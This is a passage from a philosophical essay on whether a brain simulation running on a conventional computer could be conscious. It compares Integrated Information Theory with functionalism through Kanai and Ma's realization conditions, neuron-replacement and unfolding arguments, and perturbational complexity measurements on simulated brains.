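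The drawback is that the functionalist has to care about the actual path from cause to effect, as well as what the system would have done. This makes her view more like a causal-structure theory. Defenders of IIT can't use this against her, because their theory conflicts with Maudlin's third claim too. According to IIT, disabling a silent neuron can change an experience even though the brain's activity at that moment is the same.

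### Kanai and Ma's conditions

Kanai and Ma try to define what the machine must share with the brain. In their account, a system *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires under all relevant inputs and interventions. *Intrinsic realization* also requires that the states be the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect what the system does, regardless of how an observer labels them.

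They build these ideas into a relation between two systems, *intrinsic causal-computational realization*. The machine M realizes the organization of the brain B if there is a one-to-one match between their states, their inputs, the interventions someone could make, and the things someone could measure. The match must survive every change of state:

$$h\left(\Delta_B^{a,\omega}(s)\right)=\Delta_M^{a',\omega'}(h(s))$$

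Here *s* is a state of the brain and *h*(*s*) is the matching state of the machine. Δ gives the next state after an intervention *a* with input ω, and *a′* and ω′ are the matching intervention and input for the machine. Intervening on the brain and then finding the matching machine state therefore gives the same result as finding the matching state first and then intervening on the machine.

Measurements after an intervention, including those of internal parts, must match too. The machine must also include counterparts of everything that belongs to the target's organization. On any theory in which part of a person's body or surroundings is essential to her consciousness, a simulation of her brain alone doesn't meet the condition.

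Kanai and Ma illustrate the relation with a circuit of two binary variables. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input is 1 (the XOR operation):

$$x_{t+1}=y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=x_t\oplus u_t$$

The output is *x*. The table shows a run from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, first undisturbed and then with an experimenter setting *y* to 0 at step 1.

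| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input *u* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| *x*, undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *y*, undisturbed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*, with *y* set to 0 at step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *y*, with *y* set to 0 at step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A *recurrent machine* has one register for *x* and another for *y*, and repeatedly updates them according to the rule. If an experimenter sets the *y* register to 0 at step 1, the later values change exactly as in the table. This machine realizes the circuit's organization, whether its registers are made of silicon or another stable material.

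An *unfolded circuit* has a separate pair of parts for each step and never overwrites them. It gives the same outputs as the recurrent machine for any run no longer than the circuit. Setting *y* to 0 at step 1 alone also produces the same later values in both. The two differ when the experimenter holds *y* at 0 from step 1 onwards. In the recurrent machine, she clamps one register and the output is 0 at every later step. In the unfolded circuit, if she clamps only the *y* part for step 1, the output at step 4 is still 1, because other parts calculate the later values of *y*. She would have to clamp several parts to get the same effect, so the interventions on the two machines don't match one to one.

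A *lookup table* stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. It needs 16 entries for histories of four inputs and more than a million for histories of twenty. It matches the circuit's outputs perfectly, but no part of it plays the role of *y*, so the experimenter has nothing to set to 0. (The 117-unit computer also looks things up, but its registers hold the present state, so it resembles the recurrent machine.)

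The unfolded circuit fails because nothing in it remains *y* from one step to the next. Kanai and Ma don't claim that this persistence matters for consciousness. It would also be missing from a Hill-Tononi program that wrote each new voltage to a new place in memory. A functionalist who thinks that such a program still realizes the circuit could follow Chalmers's suggestion and use pointers to identify the variable as it moves. But someone might then say that *y* also keeps its identity as it moves through the unfolded circuit, so the difference between the program and the unfolded circuit needs a better explanation. It may be that the program uses the same instructions to find and update the voltage at every step, while the unfolded circuit needs new parts for each step.

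### A theorem with a large "if"

Kanai and Ma use these definitions to prove that if a property depends only on a system's intrinsic causal-computational organization, then a machine that realizes a brain's organization has that property whenever the brain does. They acknowledge that the proof is almost immediate. The theorem leaves open the hard questions of whether consciousness is such a property and whether a given computer meets the conditions.

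The formal framework also covers only systems with finitely many states that change deterministically in steps. This describes Hill's program well but not a cat's brain, which is noisy and continuous. Kanai and Ma therefore add an approximate version. If two systems' organizations differ by less than ε, and a small difference in organization changes experience by at most *L* times that difference, then their experiences differ by less than *L*ε. Using smaller time steps might reduce ε, but nobody knows how to measure these differences or whether *L* is small. If *L* is large, so that tiny physical changes could greatly alter an experience, the approximation would guarantee little.

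Kanai and Ma say only that an ordinary computer, which keeps both program and data in memory, "may or may not satisfy" their conditions. This depends on whether the hardware and the simulated system running on it together have the right states and respond to interventions in the right way.

### Changing one stored voltage

We can apply part of this test to the Hill-Tononi model. Suppose neuron 1,000, in the deep cortical layers, has a stored voltage of −70 millivolts, and a programmer changes it to −50. The neuron fires, and 8 milliseconds (32 steps) later, a cell it connects to in the reticular nucleus receives the input. If that cell is close to its threshold, it fires and inhibits a relay cell in the thalamus, which may then miss a spike it would otherwise have produced.

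If the model is accurate, raising the corresponding neuron's voltage with an electrode in the cat should have the same effects in the same order. By contrast, if someone changes neuron 1,000's voltage to −50 during the playback, the program replaces it with the recorded value at the next step, and no other neuron's voltage changes. The running simulation therefore does more than describe the circuit, because the altered voltage is a physical change in the machine that causes other physical changes in the order the model specifies.

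A full match would need many more interventions. For example, an experimenter could block the potassium channels of just one neuron in a cat. A program that stored a single potassium leak for the whole network couldn't reproduce that intervention, because changing the value would affect every neuron. A programmer could easily fix the problem by storing a separate value for each neuron.

Defenders of IIT can accept all these results. They reply that one stored voltage affects another only through the shared processor, and that this doesn't give the simulated neurons causal powers of their own. On their view, the experiment shows that the processor works correctly, and the processor's parts are the physical causes.

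Chalmers's answer to Searle suggests how a functionalist might respond. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons with demons that play the same causal role, then letting one demon take over from several others, until a single demon, which he calls a "causal facilitator", does everything by updating marks on paper. The organization that matters is in the marks, because each mark affects the others through the demon just as each neuron affected the others through its synapses. A processor core plays the demon's role in a computer, where, as Chalmers puts it, "circuits and voltages push each other around" much as neurons do.

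The comparison overlooks an intervention that is possible on the computer but has no close counterpart in the brain. If the processor's adder broke, every simulated neuron would go wrong at once, and no injury to a few cells in the cortex would do that. Kanai and Ma compare only *admissible* interventions, those that belong to the system's own physical organization. The adder is certainly part of the computer's, so they would need a reason to leave it out.

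A functionalist could reply that every neuron also depends on a single organ, the heart, and nobody thinks this prevents neurons from having their own causal powers. But the heart keeps neurons alive and doesn't carry their signals. The adder helps determine which neurons fire and when, so it's harder to treat as part of the background.

### Whether a simulated neuron needs parts of its own

The obvious functionalist position is that shared machinery doesn't matter as long as the stored states affect one another correctly. Derek Shiller, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, argues that functionalists may need to require more. Even if consciousness depends on abstract organization, it doesn't follow that everything that can be mapped onto that organization is conscious. Chalmers already excludes some mappings by requiring a separate region for each part. Shiller thinks the things playing the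 roles may also need *integrity*, meaning that they correspond straightforwardly to the system's physical parts, play their roles because of their own internal powers, and continue to exist over time.

A biological neuron meets all three criteria. It is a definite physical object, its own membrane and channels make it fire, and it lasts for years. In Hill's original program, neuron 1,000's memory cells are also definite physical objects, and they last as long as the simulation. But the processor turns the old voltage into the new one, so the memory cells don't play the neuron's role by their own powers. If we include the processor, the parts that play the role of neuron 1,000 overlap with those that play the role of every other neuron.

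A functionalist who accepts Shiller's requirements might therefore agree with Tononi and Koch that this simulation isn't conscious, without calculating φ<sub>s</sub> or accepting IIT's axioms. She could still disagree with them about other digital computers. If each simulated neuron had its own processor core, as might nearly be possible on Fugaku, the core and its memory would calculate the neuron's voltage and determine when it fired. This would come much closer to meeting Shiller's requirements, whether or not the core is irreducible in IIT's sense.

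It is less clear that functionalists *should* accept the requirements. Chalmers's conditions already exclude rocks and walls, and the altered-voltage test already excludes playbacks. Someone content with those results may see no reason to care whether one core or sixty thousand do the arithmetic, especially since the simulated neurons would fire at the same simulated times either way. The best reason to care comes from Olympia. A functionalist who says that the right responses must also come about in the right way needs an account of which ways are right. Requiring each neuron to act by its own powers is one such account, and it would make the answer for a simulated brain depend on how the programmer divides the work among the processors.

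## Neuron replacement and unfolding: arguments for choosing between function and causal structure

Even if the running program has the brain's causal organization, functionalists still need a reason to think that experience depends on that organization rather than on the physical structure that IIT measures. Two arguments are meant to provide one by showing that theories like IIT must be wrong. In the first, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time. In the second, a network with loops is replaced by one without them. Neither replacement changes what the person or network reports.

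### Fading and dancing qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) His first argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of someone's brain, with the same causal organization down to the level of neurons, has no experience at all. Call it Robot.
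2. A surgeon could get from the person to Robot by swapping one neuron at a time for a chip that responds as the neuron did. The organization stays the same at every stage, so the behaviour does too.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron could switch a whole field of experience on and off, which is very hard to believe.
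5. If it fades, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where he claims to see bright red, and feels a mild twinge where he complains of a throbbing headache.
6. Joe is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. That is hard to believe too.

Chalmers concludes that the assumption in step 1 is probably false and Robot has experiences, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. His conclusion relies most heavily on step 6. People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience, as when blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is intact. Searle suggested that someone whose neurons were being replaced would know the truth but be unable to say it, and would hear his own voice describe a red object. But nothing in the person's brain could correspond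 to this thought, because every part is doing what it would have done without the surgery.

Joe's good reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the intact organization of his brain. Robot reasons just as well for the same reason. Anyone who thinks Robot can reason perfectly and experience nothing has already separated reasoning from experience, so they should see Joe as a milder case of that separation.

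In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a particular kind of holistic structure. If some systems are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, the people in the middle of the replacement series may not be clear cases of dim experience. Defenders of IIT can't easily use this reply. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), Larissa Albantakis, the first author of the main article on IIT 4.0, writes that experiences can differ greatly in richness, but that being a given system either feels like something or doesn't.

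In his second argument, Chalmers allows that Robot may be conscious but asks whether its experiences could differ from the person's, so that it sees blue where she sees red. He divides the surgery into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that step and installs it beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch between the two. When the experimenter flips the switch back and forth, her experience of the apple on the desk changes from red to blue and back, yet she notices nothing because the rest of her brain gets the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" even less credible than Joe, and the argument works equally well if the silicon circuit dims her experience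 instead of changing its colour.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd that experience could change without our noticing. If the back of the brain sends exactly the same signals to the front, introspection could well miss a real change in experience. Chalmers has a further worry. The molecules in our neurons are always changing without affecting what the neurons do, so if experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be changing now without our noticing. This counts against theories on which the exact material matters. IIT can avoid the problem because it ties experience to how the units affect one another, which replacing molecules usually doesn't change.

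The second argument also has a gap when applied to simulations, because a circuit that runs much slower than a brain, as the mouse simulation on Fugaku does, can't take over part of a living brain. Chalmers would slow the rest of the brain to match. He admits that this leaves open whether a change of speed could alter experience, though he sees no reason to believe it could.

### One chip per neuron or one computer for all of them

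In Chalmers's main version of the surgery, a separate chip replaces each neuron, so the patient ends up with the electronic brain. Under IIT, such a brain can be conscious if the chips meet the theory's rules for units, so IIT doesn't require the patient's experience to fade. Tononi and Koch can therefore accept that Robot is conscious and still deny that a program is.

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, closed this gap in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. In his version, tiny robots plug into the brain but act only as communication devices. They send each neuron's input to one external computer, which calculates the neuron's response and sends it back. Once two connected neurons have both moved to the computer, the connection between them exists only in the program.

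If the robots choose neurons at random, the physical loops disappear faster than the neurons. With half the neurons moved, only a quarter of the original connections run entirely through living tissue. Another quarter exist only in the program, and the other half pass between the brain and the computer. With 90% of the neurons moved, 1% of the connections run entirely through tissue.

Chalmers's functionalism treats the two operations alike because both preserve the organization. According to IIT, the first might leave the patient's consciousness intact, but the second would remove nearly all of it. A functionalist who accepts Shiller's requirement that each neuron act by its own powers might agree with IIT. The replacement argument therefore challenges IIT only in Shanahan's version, where the patient's brain ends up as a simulation on a conventional computer.

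Shanahan infers that Tononi and Koch must expect her experience to fade gradually, but the exclusion postulate suggests that it would sometimes drop suddenly. Suppose that the patient's complex has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 10 at first, and that a smaller region within it would have 6. As neurons move to the computer, the complex's φ<sub>s</sub> falls. Once it is below 6, the smaller region becomes the complex, and everything outside that region immediately stops contributing to her experience. Chalmers rejects such sudden losses because they would require brute discontinuities in the laws of nature. In IIT, the jump comes from a rule that picks the highest of several gradually changing numbers. This gives IIT an answer to step 4, but it also means that moving a single neuron could remove a large part of the patient's experience without changing anything she says.

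### Twin Tononi and the trustworthiness of reports

Shanahan then imagines that the patient is Tononi, who knows nothing about the operation. This "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his inactive neurons. He could refuse to believe the scan, conclude that he isn't conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection. Tononi and Koch would have to say that he was wrong to do so.

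Twin Tononi's change of mind wouldn't be evidence for functionalism, because both theories predict the same words from a faithful simulation.

A variation with money is harder to dismiss. Suppose a switch can reactivate the biological neurons, updated with everything the simulated ones have been through. Experimenters torture Twin Tononi and then flip the switch. The restored Tononi remembers agony, although by his own theory he felt almost nothing. The experimenters offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memory from the simulation before switching him back. If IIT is right, he would earn the money while feeling almost nothing and remembering none of it. Shanahan bets that nobody would accept, however poor or devoted to the theory.

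He is probably right, but someone could believe IIT and still refuse. A person 95% confident in it would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of real torture for $10,000, and hardly anyone is sure enough of any theory of consciousness to take that offer.

Shanahan also asks how Tononi knows that he is conscious. Nobody forms this belief by measuring the Φ of their own brain. The causes that lead Tononi to say "I am conscious" have counterparts in the simulation, where Φ is negligible, so his high Φ seems to play no part in his saying it. A defender of IIT could reply that the neurons whose cause-effect structure *is* his experience also help to cause his words, even if different machinery could produce the same words. Similarly, a thermometer can show 20 degrees because of the room's temperature, even though someone could paint the same reading on a broken one.

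The reply works for a brain and a computer considered separately, but not for the operation that turns one into the other. If a thermometer kept showing 20 degrees while a room got colder and colder, we would normally conclude that it doesn't measure temperature. IIT implies that the patient's reports would behave the same way during the operation, staying unchanged while consciousness diminished.

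In ordinary life this is not much of a problem for IIT, because when Φ falls in deep sleep or under an anaesthetic, the brain's functions change too, so people's reports remain a good guide to their experience. But IIT implies that a sane and honest person could lose nearly all her experience without being able to notice, and that her assurances to the contrary would be worthless as evidence. The replacement argument also has an odd consequence for functionalists who rely on it. If the surgeon replaced the neurons with people who exchange radio messages, or with water pipes, the result would be conscious, as Chalmers agrees.

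### Unfolding a loop

Chalmers thinks carrying out the switch experiment would be pointless, because we already know the subject would report no change. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) turns this sort of stalemate into an objection to every theory that separates consciousness from function. It starts from the mathematical fact that a network without loops can match the inputs and outputs of any network with loops as closely as we like.

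For example, a system could consist of a lamp and two units, A and B. Each unit is on at the next step if the lamp or the other unit is on now. One flash of the lamp turns both units on, and they then keep each other on. The state of A therefore shows whether the lamp has flashed.

To unfold this loop for three steps, we build three pairs of units. The first pair, A<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>1</sub>, comes on if the lamp is on at the first step. A<sub>2</sub> comes on if the lamp is on at the second step or B<sub>1</sub> is on, and B<sub>2</sub> follows the same rule with A<sub>1</sub> in place of B<sub>1</sub>. The third pair depends in the same way on the lamp at the third step and on the second pair. If the lamp is off, then on, then off, the first pair stays off, the lamp turns on the second pair, and the second pair turns on the third. A<sub>3</sub> ends up on, as A does in the loop. Of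 the eight possible sequences of three lamp states, both networks output "no" for the one in which the lamp is never on and "yes" for the other seven.

A and B affect each other, so together they have a φ<sub>s</sub> above zero (if they are slightly noisy, as IIT's 2025 revision requires). In the unfolded network, no pair affects an earlier one, so φ<sub>s</sub> is zero. According to IIT, only the first network's answer is accompanied by a trace of experience.

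*Neural network models and deep learning* (2019) explains that an unfolded network needs a new copy of its units for every time step. One second of the Hill-Tononi model would therefore take more than 240 million artificial neurons. With time steps of the same length, one second of a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take over 340 trillion. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) points out that some networks with loops can't realistically be unfolded. Doerig and colleagues agree that probably nobody will ever unfold a cortex, but say their argument needs only a small part of one. They imagine a feedforward implant that replaces the part of the brain that processes sound and receives and sends exactly the same spikes as the tissue it replaces. The patient would still say that she enjoys the sound of the rain.

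The unfolding argument has four premises. First, science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research are based on people's reports. Second, every network with loops has a feedforward equivalent. Third, no experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs without looking inside them. Doerig and colleagues count magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes as further inputs, so these can't distinguish the systems either. Fourth, we can't use a system's internal processes as an independent sign of consciousness, because we are trying to find out which of them matter.

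If we accept that the feedforward equivalent is conscious, causal-structure theories are false, because they imply that the loops are necessary for consciousness. If we deny it, no experiment could show that these theories are right, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that they aren't science.

They also argue in the opposite direction, that a system's Φ can be made arbitrarily high without changing what the system does. Aaronson's polynomial device turns the numbers 3 and 5 into 1 and 6. A feedforward circuit can undo this by subtracting 1 from 6 to get 5, then subtracting 5 from 1 to get −4, which equals 3 modulo 7. An engineer could therefore insert a large device of this kind into any network and immediately cancel its effect, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. With a different device, she could build a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

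Measures inspired by IIT distinguish waking people from sleeping ones well. Doerig and colleagues think this is because brains have limited space inside the skull and so rely on loops, which let a small network do a great deal. An awake brain that is processing a lot of information will therefore have high integration whether or not integration is what makes it conscious. This alternative explanation is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on the rest of their argument.

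### Can experience vouch for reports?

Tononi and Koch had already accepted that feedforward equivalents exist. They wrote in *Consciousness* that this has a "rather startling consequence", and that there can be no ultimate Turing test for consciousness, meaning no behavioural test that would settle the question for every system. Doerig and colleagues think this admission takes IIT outside science, which IIT's defenders deny.

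In *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020), Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun object that the argument assumes a behaviourist and functionalist outlook. According to the summary in SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they amend the argument's premises by adding, in effect, "except for consciousness". They also think that when we compare a human with a black box, we may use what we know about the human's internal structure as evidence that she is conscious.

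On its own, the added exception only restates the disagreement, but Albantakis gives a reason to accept it. A healthy adult who says she sees red can check her words against her own experience. If IIT is right, the unfolded system has no experience to check against, so we have a reason to trust her report that doesn't apply to the system's.

But the woman can check only her own reports. She trusts other people's reports because those people are like her in both function and structure. A functionalist can extend the same trust to a simulation that matches her function, while a defender of IIT will extend it only to systems with a similar structure. She can't tell from her own experience which similarity matters.

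Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, propose restricting the systems on which the science of consciousness is built, rather than its methods. This is sensible up to a point. People can discover that a spring drives the hands of an old clock even though electric clocks exist. Similarly, finding high φ<sub>s</sub> in the cortex of people in dreamless sleep would be a serious problem for IIT, whatever reports an unfolded network might produce. The unfolding argument therefore doesn't show that IIT is untestable in people.

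It does show that we can't check IIT's claim about a simulated thalamocortical system by asking the simulation whether it is conscious. The simulation is itself a substitute that gives the same reports as the brain, even though its program and hardware both contain loops. If the science of consciousness covers only people and creatures much like them, IIT's claim that this machine would experience next to nothing and the functionalist's claim that it would be conscious are both extrapolations.

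Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that accepting IIT means rejecting its own foundations. They reason that if consciousness can vary without any measurable effect, it has no causal power, and we can't trust reports about first-person experience, on which IIT bases its axioms.

Shanahan's thought experiment illustrates the worry, since Twin Tononi would write exactly the same axioms as Tononi. But the axioms could still be true, and readers could still confirm them by attending to their own experience, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as immediate and irrefutable, so Herzog and colleagues' conclusion is too strong. If IIT is right, though, nobody can treat another system's agreement with the axioms as evidence without first knowing what kind of system it is. This seriously limits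 a theory meant to apply to everything from infants to computers.

### The same problem for functionalists

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that unfolding is just one case of a problem that affects most theories of consciousness. Testing a theory involves comparing two things. The theory uses data about the inside of a system to *predict* an experience, and the experimenter uses reports or other behaviour to *infer* one. For a set of data *o*, the theory fails if

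$$\mathrm{inf}(o)\notin \mathrm{pred}(o)$$

that is, if the inferred experience isn't among those the theory predicts.

Suppose a subject reports seeing a cat, and a theory predicts from her brain activity that she does. A second system gives the same report but has different internal workings, and the theory predicts that it has no experience. The experimenter infers from the report that this system sees a cat too, so prediction and inference disagree. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal workings can always vary independently of reports, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false. If predictions depend strictly on the same data as the inferences, the two can never disagree, and no experiment could refute the theory.

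The proof assumes that the same report always justifies the same inference. A defender of IIT will reject this assumption, because she trusts the report from a person but not from the substitute. It is also strange to call a theory false because of a machine that nobody has built and whose experience nobody knows. The result is better understood as a warning that reports alone can't test a theory's claims about systems that behave alike but differ greatly inside.

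Doerig and colleagues claim that the unfolding argument doesn't apply to functionalist theories. They sketch a feedforward version of the global workspace, in which each layer copies the workspace's contents to the next, and other networks can read them at any layer. They say this preserves the broadcasting, so workspace theory would imply the same thing about both versions. But the unfolding argument does apply to recurrent processing theory, even when it is read as a theory about computation. Chandaria and colleagues read it that way and still take it to imply that purely feedforward networks are unconscious, however intelligent they become.

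Even workspace theory may be open to the same objection. A lookup table that matched every input and output would have no identifiable modules or workspace. Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that such a table "truly implements a global workspace". A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious is relying, as IIT does, on internal workings that reports don't reveal. If she accepts that it is conscious, she risks reducing her theory to the claim that whatever behaves as if it were conscious is conscious.

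Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, claims to prove that no substitutions exist for a very broad class of functionalist theories, which he calls Level-1. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the dilemma to functionalism by substituting programs instead of machines. Every function that a computer can calculate has a shortest program that calculates it. Suppose we replace a brain simulation with the shortest program that would respond identically to every input. This program might contain nothing that corresponds to individual neurons. Hoel argues that a theory fails in the same way as IIT if it implies that the two programs differ in consciousness, and that it is trivial if it must imply that they are the same, because the details of the original program then make no difference.

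Hoel thinks theories based on continual learning avoid the dilemma. He cites a result by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feedforward network can't substitute for a recurrent network whose connections keep changing. If so, a brain simulation would need lasting changes in its synapses, as well as the brief depletion and recovery in the Hill-Tononi model. It isn't obvious how far continual learning protects these theories, because over a limited period one could treat the changing connection strengths as additional variables and unfold them along with the rest of the network.

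Kanai and Ma avoid treating lookup tables and unfolded systems as equivalent to brains by requiring internal mechanisms to match as well. This seems the right choice for a functionalist who wants the simulation to be conscious but not the table. Such a functionalist, who requires a match neuron by neuron, gives different answers from one who looks only at inputs and outputs:

| System, all giving the same reports | IIT | Functionalism, matching neuron by neuron | Functionalism, inputs and outputs only |
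|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| One chip per neuron | Possibly conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Simulation on one conventional computer | Almost no consciousness | Conscious | Conscious |
| Unfolded feedforward network | Not conscious as a whole | Not guaranteed to be conscious | Conscious |
| Lookup table | Almost no consciousness | Not guaranteed to be conscious | Conscious |

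The replacement argument supports the neuron-by-neuron view, because the surgery preserves what each neuron does. The unfolding argument supports the input-output view, if it supports either. A functionalist who denies that the unfolded network is conscious can still use Chalmers's replacement argument against Tononi and Koch. She can't use Doerig's argument that IIT is unscientific because it distinguishes between systems that give the same reports, since her own view does too.

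Albantakis's defence of toy models also challenges functionalists. If a theory states sufficient conditions for consciousness, then the smallest system that meets them must be conscious, and someone can try to build it. IIT accepts this for a loop of two units. For workspace theory, the smallest system might be two neurons connected to a tiny recurrent workspace, which workspace theorists generally don't want to call conscious. Albantakis thinks it unscientific to add a minimum size just to avoid that conclusion. A functionalist can reply that consciousness needs a richer computation than the tiny network performs, but must then specify that computation, and a simulated brain will count as conscious only if it performs it.

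## What brain experiments and measurements on a simulation can show

Both sides can hold a consistent position on the thought experiments about replaced neurons, which is a reason to look for a measurement instead. Doctors have one that helps them detect consciousness in patients who can't speak or move. Researchers have also calculated it for simulated brains, with results similar to those in people.

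### A score for patients

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Tononi and Koch cited, measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. An examiner records the response with several dozen electrodes on the scalp. In an awake person, the response lasts about 300 milliseconds, according to *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*.

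To turn the response into a number, software first estimates which areas of the cortex produced it. A statistical test then compares each area at each moment with its activity before the pulse, and writes 1 if there is a reliable difference and 0 if there isn't. This gives a table with a row for each area and a column for each moment. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the table. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* gives the last step:

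$$\mathrm{PCI}=\frac{LZ}{C},\qquad C=\frac{L\,H(p)}{\log_2 L}$$

*LZ* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H(p)* is the entropy of an entry when a fraction *p* of them are 1s. *C* is roughly the number of patterns in a random table with the same fraction of 1s. Dividing by *C* prevents a response from scoring highly just because it is large. If a table has 10,000 entries and a fifth of them are 1s, *C* is about 543, so a response with 272 patterns scores 0.50 and one with 109 scores 0.20. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* explains that the examiner usually stimulates several places and keeps the highest score.

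In the original work on patients, scores ran from 0.19 to 0.31 in the vegetative state, in which people open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, and from 0.32 to 0.49 in the minimally conscious state, in which they show some. (The figures come from *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*.) In 2016, a team led by Silvia Casarotto used 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious to set a threshold of 0.31, which classified all of them correctly. When the team then tested patients, 36 of 38 in the minimally conscious state scored above the threshold, as did nine of 43 in the vegetative state. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them.

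### The same score for a simulated brain

In *COALIA*, Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019) describe a model of the whole human thalamocortical system that is far coarser than Hill and Tononi's cat model. The model divides the cortex into 66 regions and represents each by the average activity of a single population of neurons. One more population represents the thalamus. To simulate sleep, they strengthened the connections between thalamus and cortex and weakened those between cortical regions. They then simulated 30 magnetic pulses to the right motor cortex in both the waking and sleeping states and calculated the PCI.

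The awake model scored 0.52, compared with 0.51 in a person, and the sleeping model scored 0.19, compared with 0.23. The simulated activity also reached many of the same regions as in the human recording, in roughly the same order, but it faded about 100 milliseconds sooner.

The near-perfect match in the scores is less impressive than it looks, because Bensaid and colleagues marked the highest 20% of values in their tables as 1s, however weak the response was. The clinical test would produce a table full of 0s if the pulse had no reliable effect. The large gap between waking and sleep is more trustworthy.

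Other models show the same gap. In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) simulated 68 cortical regions, connected according to brain scans. They varied the strength of a current that builds up in excitatory neurons as they fire and makes them less excitable, running each setting 40 times. The PCI stayed fairly high up to 40 picoamperes and fell sharply between 40 and 60.

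In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) extended this work to anaesthetics. To imitate propofol, they lengthened the decay of inhibition at the synapses from 5 to 7 milliseconds. To imitate drugs such as ketamine and xenon, which block one type of excitatory receptor, they shortened the decay of excitation from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. Both changes lowered the PCI across 60 simulations, and so did a simulation of deep sleep.

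The model's result for the receptor blockers is right for xenon but apparently wrong for ketamine. *Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* lists ketamine anaesthesia among the conscious states, in which a magnetic pulse still produces a complex, widespread response. The mismatch is more sensibly explained by the model leaving out something about ketamine than by Sacha's computer losing consciousness when a person would have kept it. Finding such gaps is a good reason to calculate the PCI of a model.

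A waking score therefore shows that a model responds to a disturbance as an awake brain does. Under IIT, it is not evidence about whether the computer running the model is conscious. Bensaid and colleagues ran a minute of their model in 72 seconds on an ordinary two-core computer, and the computer's circuits were the same whether the model was awake or asleep. One could try to disturb the computer itself, by flipping a memory cell or interfering with the clock, and measure how compressible the response of its transistors is. But flipping a cell might do nothing until the program next read it, while interfering with the clock would disrupt almost everything at once. Nobody knows what score would count as high for a computer, because the threshold of 0.31 comes from human brains.

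The score means more to a functionalist, since it depends on how the simulated regions affect one another after an intervention. A playback of saved activity would fail the test because it wouldn't respond to the pulse. But a functionalist shouldn't treat a waking score as proof of experience. Bensaid's model has only 1,060 equations, with no individual neurons and nothing that could see, remember or plan, and it scores as high as an awake person. In people, a high PCI is a good sign of consciousness because everything else that consciousness might require is usually present too.

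### Measuring Φ from activity, and "weak" IIT

Since exact φ<sub>s</sub> is out of reach for brains, researchers have devised approximate measures that they can calculate from recordings. Marshall and colleagues list three, called empirical, decoding and geometric Φ. Empirical Φ is the easiest to explain. It asks how much better the past of the whole system predicts its present than the pasts of the separate parts predict theirs:

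$$\Phi_E = I(X_{t-1};X_t)-\sum_k I(M^k_{t-1};M^k_t)$$

*X* is the whole system, the *M*s are its parts under the chosen partition, and *I* is mutual information. In the loop where A and B copy each other with 75% reliability, each unit's present carries 0.189 bits about the other's past, so the whole system's present carries 0.377 bits about its past. A's past carries no information about A's present, because A copies B, and the same is true of B. The amount subtracted for the parts is therefore zero, and Φ<sub>E</sub> is 0.377 bits.

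In the one-way pair, where A copies itself and B copies A, the past state of the whole carries 0.332 bits of information about its present state, while the parts carry 0.189 and 0.011 bits about their own. Φ<sub>E</sub> is therefore about 0.13 bits, although the pair's φ<sub>s</sub> in IIT is exactly zero. The approximation does not detect that B has no effect on A, and IIT's argument about clocks and programs depends on that fact.

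Like the measure of the dynamic core, Φ<sub>E</sub> is calculated only from records of activity, so it would be the same for a cortex and a faithful simulation of it. Like a high PCI, a high Φ<sub>E</sub> would be evidence about the model's activity.

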